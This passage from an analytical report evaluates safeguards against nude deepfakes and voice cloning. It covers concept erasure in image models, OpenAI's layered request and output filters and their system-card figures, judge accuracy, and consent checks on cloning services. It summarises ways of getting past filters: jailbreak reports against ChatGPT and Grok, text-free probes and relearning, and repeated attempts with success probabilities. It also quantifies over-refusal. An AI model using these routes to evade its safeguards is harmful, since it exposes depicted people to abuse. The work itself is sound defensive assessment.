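|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (*ActErase*) | NudeNet | 27% | 50% |
| Lee and colleagues | NudeNet | 75% | 35% |
| Chatthee and colleagues | NudeNet | 92% | 92% |
| Xiang and colleagues | NudeNet | 76% | 79% |
| Xiang and colleagues | Stricter judge | 6% | 8% |

One likely reason is that the teams set up the older methods differently. Lee and colleagues, for example, gave every method the same list of nudity-related terms to erase, and a longer list may help UCE more than ESD. A success rate from one paper is therefore weak evidence by itself, and comparing rates across papers is unreliable.

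Removing a concept has proved harder in newer image models. In tests by Farashah and colleagues, TEA reduced average attack success from 93% to 1.1% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only from 43% to 7.5% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. If every attempt had a 7.5% chance of success, 39 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. On FLUX, with encoders trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5, attack success fell from 66% to 25%.

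### False alarms counted as attacks

Some of the remaining "successes" are mistakes by the detector. Xiang and colleagues attacked their own erased model in 118 cases. NudeNet flagged 36 of them, but the team's stricter judge found no recognisable nudity in any. Blurred areas, male torsos, clothed people, armour and puppets had set off the detector. In their test of erasing Taylor Swift, a celebrity detector counted eight successes across three of the prompt-based attacks, but none of the eight pictures looked like her.

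The stricter judge, which combines NudeNet with two questions to a language model that can process images, has the opposite fault. On 83 pictures labelled by the team, it raised no false alarms but missed four of the 19 that showed nudity. The team used the same pictures to choose the judge's thresholds, so the judge may do worse on others. Even for the unaltered model, the optimised attack's measured success rate fell from 100% with NudeNet to 40% with the stricter judge. Correcting for the known misses would raise the 40% only to about 50%.

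Farashah and colleagues rechecked their FLUX pictures with a similar language model. For one set of attacks, the success rate measured with NudeNet was 72% before erasure and 48% after it. With the language model, it was 47% before and 16% after. The choice of judge therefore changed the estimated reduction from one third to two thirds.

### What remains when the words no longer work

A model that resists prompts for a concept may still be able to draw it. Xiang and colleagues also tested erased models with a probe that bypasses text. According to the stricter judge, the probe recovered nudity in 42% of cases from the unaltered model and in 47% from the STEREO version, which had almost completely resisted the prompt-based attacks in the same comparison. STEREO had cut the model's connection between words and nudity but left its ability to draw nudity in place.

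VisualErase reduced the recovery rate to zero, and an experiment with Van Gogh's style suggests that this depended on training the model without captions as well as with them. The probe still recovered the style in 66% of cases when Xiang and colleagues trained the model only with captions, but in none when they also trained it without captions. Members of the same team developed the probe, so VisualErase may work better against it than against a method developed by someone else.

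### Damage to other pictures

The simplest way to make a concept unrecoverable is to damage the model. Lee and colleagues compared removal methods on ten objects and three artistic styles, using two probes that interfere with the generation process. For each method, the table gives the worse of the two probe results and how often a classifier still recognised unrelated concepts.

| Method | Erased concept recovered | Unrelated concepts still recognised |
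|---|---|---|
| UCE | 43% | 75% |
| ESD (one version) | 38% | 71% |
| STEREO | 3% | 53% |
| HiRM | 9% | 81% |

STEREO was the hardest to defeat but failed on nearly half of the unrelated concepts. HiRM was somewhat easier to defeat but preserved much more of the unrelated content. The results for the three older methods come from an earlier study that used the same procedure. The concepts did not include nudity, which can appear in many poses and settings, so the balance between resistance and preservation may be different for it.

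*ActErase* reports similar damage from STEREO. After STEREO erased one kind of object, such as a church or a French horn, a classifier recognised other objects only 39% to 60% of the time. With TRCE, the rate stayed above 90%, but TRCE failed to erase churches, which still appeared in 72% of the pictures requested.

Chatthee and colleagues measured how much erasing nudity from an image model changed the ordinary pictures it produced. The change was about 22 times as large with STEREO as with DUO, but STEREO resisted the following two attacks more consistently. One succeeded 4% of the time against STEREO and 1% against DUO, while the other succeeded 8% of the time against STEREO and 47% against DUO.

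As with data filtering, general quality scores may not reveal damage to things that resemble the erased concept, because they usually rely on captions of everyday scenes. Chatthee and colleagues also checked whether erasing Barack Obama changed pictures of other famous people, such as Will Smith. Their method, which limits how far the erased concept may move from a general category such as "person", caused less damage of this kind than competing methods, but an optimised attack still recovered nudity 83% of the time.

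### Why erasing celebrities does not protect private people

Erasing a well-known person can work. Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once, and a detector then recognised them in fewer than 1% of pictures. It still recognised 100 other celebrities in 83% of their pictures, compared with 90% before. Some rival methods succeeded partly by not drawing a face. With one of them, ESD, between a quarter and a third of the pictures of the erased celebrities contained no detectable face.

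These methods work on names that the model already associates with a face, and it usually has no such association for a private person. Users supply the face instead, by uploading a photograph or fine-tuning the model on several, and erasing names does not prevent this. A developer also could not compile a complete list of private people, and would have to collect their names and pictures to try.

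Private people therefore depend on the erasure of nudity, which does not require the developer to know who they are. But the benchmarks described above mostly start from text, and nudification starts from a photograph. An editing model with a low attack success rate on text prompts may still undress a clothed person in an uploaded picture.

### The cost to art and medicine

Nudity also appears in life drawing, classical sculpture, anatomy textbooks and pictures of breast examinations. Lee and colleagues erased a list of terms that included anatomical words. They used a language model as a second judge, and it gave a picture of a nude white statue the worst possible safety score. TEA's training prompts include artistic nude photography and nude maternity portraits as content to remove.

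Researchers do not know how much useful ability a model loses when a concept is removed. Chatthee and colleagues tested whether erasing one artist's style harmed the model's ability to imitate others. For nudity, they tested only everyday pictures because no standard set of related concepts existed, so a model could lose the ability to illustrate a mastectomy scar without any change in its score. Developers could measure the loss with a fixed set of medical and artistic requests and have people who work in those fields judge the results.

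How much it matters to lose all nudity also depends on the product. A company that sells a general image generator may accept the loss, since many such companies already forbid nudity in their rules. A hospital or an art school would need a model that can still generate nudity, with access limited to people who have a reason to use it.

### Relearning

Most robustness tests assume that the attacker cannot change the model. Farashah and colleagues consider attackers who can read every weight, but they explicitly exclude relearning, so their results do not show what happens when someone fine-tunes the model on a small set of pictures of the erased concept. Gao and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 to prevent this kind of recovery, but the comparisons above do not include it.

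Relearning an erased concept is likely to be easy. The Pokémon test by Creţu and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can add even a character that was absent from the training data. An erased model was already trained on the concept and, as the text-free probe showed, can often still draw it. Fine-tuning may only have to reconnect that ability to a word.

An erasure can survive some later changes to the model. Lee and colleagues combined their altered encoder with an image network fine-tuned to produce more attractive pictures, and the erased objects did not reappear in the examples they show. That fine-tuning had a harmless purpose and did not change the encoder, so the result is little evidence of how the erasure would hold up against a deliberate attempt to reverse it.

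Users of a hosted model cannot alter its weights, so resistance to prompts is the relevant measure, and the best recent methods offer a useful extra barrier. For an open-weight model, a developer who relies on erasure should also report how many pictures and how much computing it takes to restore the concept. Creţu and colleagues call this the time needed to alter the model, *t*₁, and an attack success rate of 1% on prompts does not measure it.

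## Refusals and filters around hosted image generators

A company that hosts an image generator can check every request and every picture. OpenAI reports measurements of such checks in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

### The path of a request

Suppose a ChatGPT user uploads a holiday photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI first has a large language model compare the request with the company's rules. If the request breaks a rule, the service refuses it before the image generator receives anything. Refusing at this stage uses the least computation because the generator has not run.

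A request that passes goes to the monitoring model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model and trained to reason about the rules and the user's intent. The company also analyses the uploaded picture and the text together to catch malicious edits. This matters for nudification because a filter that examined them separately could accept a photograph of a clothed woman and an instruction to undress a shop mannequin, which are each harmless but together make a prohibited request.

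If generation goes ahead, the same model inspects the finished picture, because a harmless request can occasionally produce one that breaks the rules.

OpenAI continues to monitor use after the model generates an image and runs several extra evaluations for high-risk content involving minors. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images, with guidance on building it into a child-safety system.

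Pictures from Images 2.5 also carry metadata about their origin and an invisible watermark called SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind. These marks can show that a picture came from an AI system, which may help expose a fake used in a scam. They offer less protection to the colleague in the example, because a sexual picture can humiliate her even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

### What each check catches

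The April 2026 test of Images 2.0, which produced the 27 missed images mentioned earlier, also measured each filter separately. For the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took the images that its grading model had classified as breaking the rules and checked whether each filter would have stopped them, both in the standard mode and in the thinking mode, where the model reasons before it generates an image.

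| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the check on the picture | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the check on the request | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The thinking mode produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the same requests through it again to collect more, which is why its total is larger.

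A second filter is useful only if it catches what the first one misses. In the standard mode, the request check caught 60 of the 87 violations that the picture check missed, or 69%, compared with 77% overall. In the thinking mode, it caught 49 of 107, or 46%, compared with 48% overall. The two filters therefore made largely unrelated mistakes. However, OpenAI used a fixed list of requests, and people who adjust their requests after each refusal may find ones that get past both filters.

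Training the model to avoid violations helped less than it first appears from the table. The thinking mode broke the rules less than a third as often as the standard mode, but the filters missed three times as large a share of its violations. Nearly the same share of all attempts therefore ended in an unsafe picture that no filter caught (0.84% compared with 0.87%). If the filters had missed only 3.9% of its violations, as in the standard mode, the thinking mode's figure would have been about 0.26%. The violations that remain after training appear to be the ones that filters also tend to miss, so a developer cannot estimate the combined failure rate by measuring each safeguard alone and multiplying the results.

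### Results for Images 2.5

OpenAI tested two versions of Images 2.5, called Flare and Sunburst, and retested Images 2.0 for comparison. As before, it wrote the requests to elicit violations, so the rates do not measure how often ordinary users see unsafe pictures. Each request had one of three outcomes: the user would have seen a safe picture, the filters would have blocked the request or the result, or the user would have seen an unsafe picture.

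| Requests | Outcome | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Flare | 2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Safe picture | 75.2% | 79.4% | 77.0% |
| All | Blocked | 23.1% | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| All | Unsafe picture shown | 1.64% | 1.41% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | Safe picture | 10.4% | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Sexual | Blocked | 87.6% | 84.5% | 89.1% |
| Sexual | Unsafe picture shown | 2.07% | 1.04% | 0.52% |

The rate for Images 2.0 was 0.9% in April and 1.64% in September. OpenAI does not explain the increase. The September test may have used harder requests or a different grader, and the company had also kept changing its filters. The difference between the two Images 2.0 rates was larger than the difference between Images 2.0 and Sunburst in the same test, so comparing rates from different cards is unreliable.

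Filters block a much larger share of sexual requests than of other requests. About three quarters of all requests ended in a safe picture, but only 10% to 15% of the sexual ones did, and the filters blocked nearly all the rest. Among requests that did not end in a safe picture, Sunburst's filters missed about 0.6% of the sexual ones, compared with 4.7% overall. Because the service relies so heavily on filters for sexual requests, users making them would get very different results if the filters stopped working.

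The improvement from 2.07% to 0.52% is based on very few pictures. OpenAI does not give the number of sexual requests, but the percentages in all three columns fit a set of 193, with four unsafe pictures from Images 2.0, two from Flare and one from Sunburst. If the set was that small, Sunburst's true rate on such requests could be almost 3%.

OpenAI used McNemar's test to check whether the differences could be due to chance. The test compares two systems on the same requests and considers only those on which their outcomes differ. None of the reductions in unsafe pictures was statistically significant at the usual 5% level (*p* < 0.05). No reduction could have been significant for sexual requests, because if Images 2.0 failed on only four, even a successor that never failed would give a *p*-value of 0.125. OpenAI would need a much larger set of sexual requests to detect an improvement of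 this size.

The September results also give no separate rate for deepfake pornography. The sexual category does not distinguish real people from invented ones, and OpenAI puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a miscellaneous category with religious satire and other subjects. The rates of unsafe pictures in the miscellaneous category were 2.08% for Images 2.0, 1.53% for Flare and 1.64% for Sunburst. A private person cannot tell from either category's rate how well the service protects her.

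OpenAI has since replaced the model with Images 2.6, released on 4 November 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a new system card covering its safety evaluations and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. At that scale, one prohibited image per million would mean 4,000 a week. A test made up of hard requests cannot show whether the real number is higher or lower, because nobody outside the company knows how often people make such requests.

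### How the judge changes the rate

All these rates depend on an automatic grader. In April, OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgements, which evens out random inconsistency, but a grader that misapplies a rule can make the same mistake all ten times. OpenAI acknowledges that automatic labels may contain errors, and neither the April nor the September results include a comparison with human judgement.

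Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, compared the judges that academic researchers often use with hand labels for about 1,300 generated pictures. Most of the comparison concerned female nudity on hosted services. The team counted only pictures that the labellers considered explicit violations, not borderline ones. It calculated each judge's recall, the share of real violations it found, and its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct.

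Together, these two numbers show how far a judge distorts a reported rate. If a test contains *V* real violations, a judge with recall *R* finds *RV* of them. Since these make up a share *P* of its alarms, where *P* is its precision, the number of violations it reports is

*RV* / *P*

A judge with equal precision and recall therefore reports the right total even though it is wrong about individual pictures. The published values imply the following results for every 100 real violations:

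| Judge | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8 found, 4 false alarms | 24 found, 10 false alarms | 5 found, 24 false alarms |
| InternVL2 | 79 found, 147 false alarms | 95 found, 193 false alarms | 95 found, 233 false alarms |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with strict criteria | 70 found, 34 false alarms | 71 found, 33 false alarms | 91 found, 71 false alarms |

DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2 are OpenAI models, and Nano Banana 2 is Google's. InternVL2 and Gemini are general models that can process images. On the DALL·E 3 pictures, NudeNet's count of violations would have been about an eighth of the true number, and InternVL2's more than twice the true number. These ratios apply only to samples with a similar mix of pictures. If violations were rarer, false alarms would make up a larger part of each count.

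NudeNet, which raised false alarms over armour and male torsos in tests of concept erasure, mainly errs here by missing violations. One likely reason is that a hosted service has already removed the pictures that are easy to detect, leaving the ambiguous ones. If so, an assessor should check a judge's accuracy on pictures from the service under test, since good results on an unfiltered model may not carry over.

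Human labels are not perfectly reliable either. The labellers, who came from the research team, often disagreed. Their agreement on nudity was between 0.46 and 0.57, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was lower for categories such as hate and self-harm, where a picture's meaning depends more on context.

Earlier results depended heavily on the choice of judge. Two studies had reported attack success rates of 86% and 31% against DALL·E 3. When Kharlapenko and colleagues repeated several earlier attacks, they found that the original judges had been wrong about most of the apparent successes. In one run, the original judge counted 55 successes out of 75 requests, while a stricter one counted five. In another, the rate fell from 100% to zero. Three other attacks still worked on the open models they were designed for but produced no human-confirmed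 violations on DALL·E 3.

The problem is worse when a program uses the judge's verdicts to improve its attacks, because it learns to produce whatever the judge flags, including harmless pictures. A rising success rate may mean only that the program has become better at exploiting the judge's mistakes.

The low rates do not prove that the services were safe, because the team could not guarantee that it had reproduced every attack at full strength. Some of the original attacks had relied on private data or carefully chosen starting material. The researchers' own automated tests produced human-confirmed nudity for 13.3% of requests to DALL·E 3, 9.5% to Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% to GPT-Image-2. Each request had three tries and counted as a success if any of them produced an explicit picture, so these figures are not comparable with OpenAI's rates per attempt. Relying on the Gemini judge without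 human review would have raised the highest rate to 24%.

### Google's filters and tests by outsiders

Google's Nano Banana 2 is built broadly like OpenAI's services, combining a check on the request, a check on the result and a model trained to avoid prohibited content, according to Kharlapenko and colleagues. They say that commercial services don't disclose exactly how their filters are arranged and often change them. Outsiders therefore have to compare the companies by testing their products, and a result may be out of date within weeks.

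The comparison above suggests that Google's model let through more nudity than OpenAI's newer one. This may be because the companies have different rules on nudity, or because the researchers' tests suited one service better. The tests also covered nudity in general, so they do not show which service better protects a real person whose photograph a user uploads.

In a June 2026 BBC report, republished by Capital FM as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, the British security company Mindgard said it had got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and violent pictures, as well as nude deepfakes of real people. OpenAI replied that it had added safeguards, but the researchers said they could still get round them.

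Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported in July that Mindgard had obtained similar pictures from Grok, although Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, did not respond to Axios.

Neither report gives an attack success rate, so they don't show how common such failures are. Mindgard told the BBC, Capital FM's source, that it first alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it.

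### The price in refused requests

Filters that stop more prohibited requests usually also stop more allowed ones. In March 2025, OpenAI published figures for both effects in the system card for GPT-4o's image generator. It compared the service with and without refusals by the chat model, which could decline a request before the other safeguards acted. Adding these refusals raised the safety score from 0.955 to 0.971, but it lowered the score for not refusing allowed requests from 0.941 to 0.856. For 1,000 requests of each kind, this means:

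| | Without chat-model refusals | With chat-model refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests that led to unsafe output | 45 | 29 |
| Allowed requests that the service refused | 59 | 144 |

The chat model therefore prevented 16 more failures and refused 85 more allowed requests, or about five for every failure prevented.

The ratio would be much higher in ordinary use, because most people do not ask for prohibited pictures. If 1,000 out of 100,000 requests were prohibited and the error rates stayed the same, the extra refusals would prevent 16 unsafe results and turn away about 8,400 allowed requests. The 8,400 figure is probably too high, because a useful test of over-refusal contains many borderline requests, and most everyday requests are not borderline. But even a small error rate affects many people when a service handles billions of requests.

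An unsafe picture can do more harm than a wrongly refused request. Someone who cannot get an illustration for a medical leaflet may lose an hour, while someone whose colleagues share a fake nude picture of her may suffer for years. A developer could reasonably accept many false refusals to prevent one such picture, although how many depends on what the company owes to the users it refuses and to the people depicted.

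The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not include an over-refusal rate, so nobody can repeat the 2025 comparison for these models. OpenAI blocked a slightly smaller share of hard requests with Images 2.5 than with Images 2.0, which suggests it did not lower the rate of unsafe pictures simply by blocking more. This is weak evidence about how often OpenAI blocks allowed requests, because the test contained none.

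Complaints show that over-refusal still happens, but not how often. In *Moderation over-refusals on gpt-image-2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked for six pictures and received none. The error message gave the category as "sexual" and indicated that the output filter had blocked them. The developer said that ChatGPT always fulfilled the same request. Because the service withheld the pictures, the developer could not tell whether the filter was wrong or the generator had added something the developer had not asked for.

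A safe alternative picture, like those Images 2.0 produces in thinking mode, can be more useful to the user than a refusal. An artist who asks for an ambiguous pose may receive a clothed figure that they can still use. A clothed figure does not help someone with a legitimate need for nudity, such as a surgeon explaining an operation.

### A consent rule for real people

OpenAI took a stricter approach to real people in its video app. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the app blocked videos of real people unless they had agreed to appear through a feature called cameo, which let users control the use of their likeness. At launch, OpenAI also barred users from generating public figures from text, restricted uploads of realistic pictures of people, and did not allow video uploads.

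Under this rule, the system first has to establish whether a real person appears and whether that person has agreed, so the filters do not have to guess at consent from context. A jealous former partner could not get a video of someone by presenting the request as harmless, as long as the system recognised that the uploaded picture showed a real person.

The rule also excludes many harmless uses. For example, a family could not animate a photograph of a dead grandmother, because she cannot consent. A person who lets friends put her in comic videos has not agreed to appear naked in them, so OpenAI applied further classifiers to videos of people who had consented, to block nudity, suggestive content, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud.

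OpenAI tested the filters with a version of the video model that it had trained to comply with requests. It ran the model on thousands of adversarial requests collected by testers, then measured how much unsafe output the filters stopped and how much allowed output they let through.

| Nudity and sexual content | Unsafe output blocked | Allowed output not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
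| With a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |

The filters would have missed 16 of every 1,000 unsafe videos that used someone's likeness and blocked 24 of every 1,000 allowed ones. They did better on both measures when a likeness was involved. A stricter threshold alone would not explain this, because it would normally block more allowed videos too. The violations may have been easier to recognise.

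The 98.40% is a share of videos that were already unsafe, so the closest figure for Images 2.0 is the 96.1% of violations that its filters caught, not the 99.1% of attempts that ended safely. Even then, the two tests used different requests and kinds of output.

These figures are also more relevant to deepfake pornography than anything in the later image cards, because OpenAI separated sexual content that used a likeness from sexual content that did not. They do not measure the consent rule itself, which would require OpenAI to report how often people made videos of someone who had not agreed and how often the system rejected people trying to use their own likeness.

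### Repeated attempts and suspended accounts

A failure rate of 1.09% would offer little protection if a person could try as often as they liked and every attempt had the same independent chance of success. By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance of at least one unsafe picture would pass one half at the 64th attempt, since

1 − (1 − 0.0109)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.504

OpenAI says the fastest version of Images 2.6 can make a picture in six seconds, so 64 attempts would take less than seven minutes. At the 0.52% rate measured for sexual requests, a user would need 133 attempts for an even chance of success.

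In practice, attempts to get past a filter are not independent, because filters tend to stop near copies of a blocked request and people learn from refusals. People can also share requests that work. Mindgard told Axios that Grok had refused several attempts, but that repeated attempts could eventually produce prohibited pictures.

Suspending accounts changes the calculation, because it limits how many times a person can fail. Let *u* be the chance that an attempt produces an unsafe picture and *b* the chance that a filter blocks it. Attempts that end in a safe picture do not count towards a suspension. Among the remaining attempts, the share that succeed is

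*q* = *u* / (*u* + *b*)

If the company suspends the account at the *k*th blocked attempt, the chance of getting an unsafe picture before then is

1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*

For sexual requests to Sunburst, *u* is 0.0052 and *b* is 0.891, so *q* is about 0.0058. With the same filter accuracy, a user who is suspended at the third blocked attempt has about a 1.7% chance of success, and one who is suspended at the tenth has about a 6% chance. Under the same assumptions, a user who is never suspended and keeps trying would eventually succeed.

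Suspending accounts works especially well here because the filters block most sexual requests outright, which gives the company a clear record of what the person is trying to do. It works less well against someone who receives a series of safe pictures, since they can learn something about the system from each one without adding a blocked request to the record. It also fails if the person can easily open another account.

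Automatically suspending users at their third blocked request would also remove some of the service's most active legitimate customers. If the filters wrongly block 2.4% of allowed requests involving a likeness, as in the Sora test, a person who makes only allowed requests of this kind would reach a third false alarm after 125 requests on average. A costume designer could make that many in a week.

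For Sora, OpenAI combined automatic detection with human review to find patterns of misuse. It notified users of penalties and let them respond. Human reviewers can tell a designer whose requests set off the filter from someone who keeps trying to undress the same woman, even though a single filter decision looks the same for both.

The image cards describe suspensions only for biological misuse, and they do not give the number of violations that leads to one. To estimate the protection against a persistent user, an assessor would need that number, how often suspended users return, and how long the company takes to act. The tests treat each request in isolation, so their results cannot show the effect of any of these.

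## Controlling whose voice can be cloned

Sora's rule required consent before a person could appear in a video. Companies that sell voice cloning face the same consent problem, because a user can upload a recording of anybody. They can offer only voices they have chosen, take the user's word that the speaker agreed, ask for evidence of consent, or refuse to clone particular voices.

| Control | What it establishes | Who remains exposed |
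|---|---|---|
| Preset voices only | The developer chose every voice that users can select | Nobody, as long as the model keeps to those voices |
| Ticked box | The user claimed to have permission | Anyone whose impersonator is willing to lie |
| Spoken consent statement | The service received a recording of the required words | Anyone whose statement an impersonator can fake |
| Live reading matched to the sample | A voice like the one in the sample has just read a new sentence | Anyone whose reading an impersonator can fake, or who reads the sentence because of a trick or a threat |
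| Blocklist | The sample does not resemble a listed voice | Everyone who is not on the list |

Requiring users to tick a box saying they have permission to clone a voice does not stop a fraudster from lying, though the company can cite the false declaration when it closes the account. A blocklist can protect politicians and film stars, but it does not help when a caller pretends to be somebody's son, because no company would think to list a private person's voice.

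As with images, consenting to a voice clone does not mean consenting to every later use of it. Requiring a live reading also excludes some of the people who need cloning most. A man who has lost his speech to illness may have hours of old recordings but cannot read a new sentence aloud, so a cloning service needs another way to confirm his identity.

### Preset voices only

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* listed unauthorised voice generation among the risks of a model that could listen and speak. In 2024 the company restricted the model to preset voices and added a classifier that stopped the output if its voice no longer matched the chosen preset. The classifier was necessary because a model that produces sound directly can drift from the voice it is supposed to use.

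GPT-Live, the current set of voice models in ChatGPT, appeared in July 2026 with nine voices. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says they are designed for conversation, not impersonation, and have safeguards against imitating a real person's voice. Developers building on GPT-Live-1 can choose from more voices, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, but OpenAI supplies those too.

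OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that testers inside and outside the company tried to make the models misbehave without the surrounding filters in place. They found voice cloning and impersonation "policy-compliant by default", and OpenAI concentrated on other problems, such as sexual content and self-harm. The card does not report how many attempts the testers made or how often the voice drifted, so readers cannot calculate an attack success rate. It also does not mention a voice classifier like the one from 2024.

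Unlike blocklists, limiting users to preset voices protects private people as well as famous ones, but it also prevents users from cloning their own voices. Preset voices do little to stop a caller from posing as a bank employee, because the victim does not know what the employee should sound like. Senator Hassan raised this problem in 2026 in letters to voice companies, noting that several offered ready-made "flirty" or "intimate" voices that could suit romance scams.

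### The 2025 audit

In March 2025, the US nonprofit Consumer Reports published its tests of six services that allow voice cloning. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing recordings. The table combines its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, with details from an NBC News story on the audit, which NBC Miami carried.

| Service | Check before cloning | Result | Price of a custom clone |
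|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Declaration by the user | No technical barrier | $5 |
| Speechify | Declaration by the user | No technical barrier | Free |
| PlayHT | Declaration by the user | No technical barrier | Free |
| Lovo | Declaration by the user | No technical barrier | Free |
| Resemble AI | Recording made in real time | The researchers defeated it easily | $1 |
| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Better, but imperfect | Free |

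News reports disagreed about how many services failed. Consumer Reports counted four, the ones that relied on a declaration. NBC counted five, because the researchers had also got past Resemble AI's check. Resemble AI told NBC that it had "robust safeguards". NBC described Descript's check as "somewhat effective", but IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that users could easily bypass Descript's statement too.

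One cloned voice per service is too small a sample for a reliable failure rate. More attempts would have added little for the four services that asked only for a declaration, because users had nothing to get around. The results for Resemble AI and Descript show that their checks could fail, but not how often an ordinary user would get past them.

Most of the companies also did not know who their customers were. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name and an email address. Someone banned from such a service can return under another name, so suspensions would do little to prevent misuse. Consumer Reports recommended that companies verify both the speaker's consent and the customer's identity, and called this a starting point.

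### A retest of Speechify

The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, describes a second test of Speechify that year, using accounts on the free and paid versions. By then Speechify displayed a script for the speaker to read aloud, but the testers found that it did not enforce the reading, so the only real requirement was to tick a box. An email address was still enough to open an account.

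They cloned the voice of a private person and then that of former president Joe Biden, which they used to repeat the message of a fake robocall from the 2024 New Hampshire primary. Cloning now required a plan advertised at $19 a month, though NBC had listed it as free the year before. That price may deter casual misuse, but it is small for someone who hopes to steal $5,000.

The complaint seeks regulatory action against Speechify, which gave its testers a reason to look for failures, and it does not report how many attempts they made. But a service that clones a former president's voice from a public speech has no working blocklist for him, however many other attempts failed. The unenforced script is in one respect more troubling than a plain checkbox, because a customer or regulator who sees it will probably assume that the company compares the reading with the text. An assessor therefore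 has to try each check rather than rely on a list of the checks on display.

### ElevenLabs' present safeguards

ElevenLabs relied on a declaration in the 2025 audit, but now describes several safeguards in *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), last updated in October. The first is a blocklist called No Go Voices, which screens uploaded samples against the voices of public officials, political candidates, celebrities and other widely recognised people. The company expands the list as elections approach. A second check, Voice CAPTCHA, compares the uploaded sample with a live recording of the user reading a newly generated script.

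Automated systems also look for prohibited content, including scams, and can block some of it before any audio is generated. If a clone gets through, ElevenLabs says it can trace the recording to the account that made it. Since 2023 the company has offered a public tool that recognises audio made with its own models, and it has recently begun to add SynthID watermarks. OpenAI has also added SynthID watermarks to supported GPT-Live audio since 31 July 2026. However, someone who gets a call that sounds like a frightened relative is unlikely to run the audio through a detector during the call.

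In principle, this is a large improvement on a checkbox, and Voice CAPTCHA could protect private people, whom the blocklist leaves out. But ElevenLabs does not say whether every kind of clone requires the live reading, and it publishes no error rate for either check. Without those facts, private people cannot tell how much harder their voices have become to copy since March 2025.

### How a live reading works

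A much smaller developer has published more about its check. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish speech system for telephone assistants and narration. Customers can order a "professional clone", for which the company fine-tunes the model on one to five minutes of a person's speech.

Before that, the speaker has to read a random sentence aloud in the browser. The system picks the sentence from about three million combinations, and it expires after 15 minutes, so an old recording of the person is useless. A speech recogniser checks that the speaker said the right words. Another program then compares the voice with the uploaded recordings.

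To do this, the second program turns each recording into a list of numbers, called a speaker embedding, that represents the sound of the voice and not the words. If **a** and **b** are the embeddings of two recordings, their similarity is

(**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

where **a** · **b** multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and ‖ ‖ is the length of an embedding. A score of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction, and a score near 0 that the voices have little in common. Alania-2 accepts a reading that scores at least 0.45. A higher threshold would stop more impostors but also turn away more genuine speakers, for example someone with a cold.

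With recordings from 13 consenting speakers, the threshold rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of impostors, or about 11 of the 2,460 pairs of recordings from different people. The 0.5% is harder to interpret. The team had only 84 pairs from the same person, so a single rejection would be 1.2%, and the 0.5% must be an estimate rather than a count. Even if the check had accepted all 84 pairs, the true rejection rate could plausibly be 3.5%.

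The impostors in this test were other speakers who were not imitating the target, so the test does not measure how often a deliberate imitator would pass. A brother or sister may also pass more often than a stranger. In a live trial, the system rejected a single reading by another person within three seconds, with a score of 0.20.

Saygili and colleagues are unusually open about what their safeguards lack:

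- The live reading applies only to professional clones. Customers can also make an "instant clone" from 3 to 30 seconds of speech, and for that they only have to declare that the speaker agreed.
- The company does not watermark its audio. It labels each response as AI-generated in the technical data that accompanies the file, which a person listening on the telephone never sees.
- It has no specific policy on public figures beyond requiring consent.

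The first gap is the most serious. In a test with four speakers, instant clones scored about 0.65 for similarity to the real voice and professional clones about 0.77. It makes sense to have a stronger check on professional clones because they are more accurate, but an instant clone may be good enough for a short call over a bad line, and an impostor would naturally choose the product with the weaker check. The company plans to add live readings for instant clones, as well as a watermark.

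The voice comparison requires biometric data. Speakers consent to the comparison separately, the system does not store their embeddings, and the company deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training.

### What Senator Hassan asked the companies

On 16 April 2026 Senator Hassan tried to obtain this kind of information from larger companies. According to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, she wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED, none of which stood accused of wrongdoing. The letters, available from the Joint Economic Committee (2026), cite the Consumer Reports audit and a 2024 investigation by the news outlet Proof, which had found few safeguards on eight cloning platforms. They ask, among other things, for

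- the number of users banned for scams, and how the company stops them from returning
- the number of users and attempts caught breaking the rules on consent, divided into those caught before the service produced a clone and those caught afterwards
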